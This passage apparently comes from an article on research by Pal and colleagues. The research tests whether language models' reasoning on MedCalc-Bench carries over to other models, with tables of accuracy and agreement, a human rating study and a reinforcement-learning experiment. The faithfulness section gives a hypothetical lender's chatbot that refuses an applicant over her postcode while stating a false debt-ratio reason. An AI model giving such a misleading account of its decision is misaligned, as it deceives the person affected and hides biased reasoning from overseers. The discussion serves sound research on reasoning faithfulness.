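Agreement rose much more than accuracy. Average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench was 29% with no reasoning, 32% when each model used its own, and at most about 40% with shared reasoning. If 66% of pairs agreed and about 40% of answers were right, at least a quarter of all pairs must have agreed on a wrong answer.

The quality of the shared reasoning made a large difference. These are the percentages of correct answers, with stated answers removed from the reasoning:

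| Reasoning supplied | Nemotron (1.5B) | OpenThinker (7B) | GPT-OSS (20B) | QwQ (32B) | DAPO-Qwen (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| The model's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 |
| Nemotron's | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS's | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |

OpenThinker's accuracy more than doubled when it was given GPT-OSS's reasoning, while GPT-OSS's accuracy nearly halved when it was given Nemotron's. Stronger models evidently followed some of the bad reasoning they were given.

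Pal and colleagues then asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning texts for clarity, ease of following and how confident they were that they had understood them. The texts came from two single models and two combinations of models. Texts that produced more agreement between models also got higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did.

This relationship is tentative, as the researchers acknowledge, because it rests on only four sources of text. The participants rated the texts without using them for a task, and many lacked the medical knowledge to check them. They may therefore have preferred the same qualities that made the texts easy for other models to follow, whether or not the reasoning was right.

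The last experiment used reinforcement learning, which here rewarded a model for correct answers to MedCalc-Bench questions. Pal and colleagues trained two smaller models in this way and gave their reasoning, before and after training, to the original five:

| Source of the reasoning | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the five readers | Agreement between the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 30% | 11% |
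| The same model, after | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| The same model, after | 45% | 44% | 46% |

Training made readers of both models' reasoning agree more often. With Llama, the readers also became more accurate. With the DeepSeek model, they agreed more than three times as often but were no more accurate. Its original reasoning had apparently been so confusing that readers agreed less often than the 25% baseline, so part of the increase in agreement may reflect clearer writing.

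### Persuasive reasoning and faithful reasoning

Pal and colleagues present their test as a measure of generalisation, not of faithfulness. The test uses only the text of an explanation and the answers of the models that read it, so the same text would get the same score if a person had written it. The difference is easy to overlook because a text that leads every reader to its author's answer looks like a good account of how the author reached it.

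Suppose a lender's chatbot refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but writes that her debt payments take up 45% of her income, above the usual limit of 40%. Other chatbots that read this will probably refuse her too, so agreement is high even though the debt played no part in the original decision. If the chatbot had given her postcode as the reason, some of the others might have rejected that reason and accepted her, in which case the faithful explanation would have scored lower than the false one.

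A chain of thought has one advantage over an explanation written afterwards. The model processes the reasoning before it answers, so the text can be a cause of the answer. In this example, the sentence about debt might even have tipped the final decision, but it would still conceal that the postcode led the chatbot to produce a reason to refuse.

Pal and colleagues point out that models can also agree because they share a bias. This is a particular concern in their study because at least three of the five models derive from the Qwen family. The same faulty step may lead related models to the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the reasoning would lead an unrelated model to that answer, or that the reasoning is correct.

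For some purposes, a model's real reasons matter little. Pal and colleagues are partly interested in scientific discovery, where a model's reasoning might teach people something new about a problem. A valid proof is useful however the model found it, and readers can check it themselves. The refused applicant cannot check the chatbot's reasons this way, because she is asking how the chatbot reached its decision. To answer her, the lender would have to change the postcode in her application and run the chatbot again.
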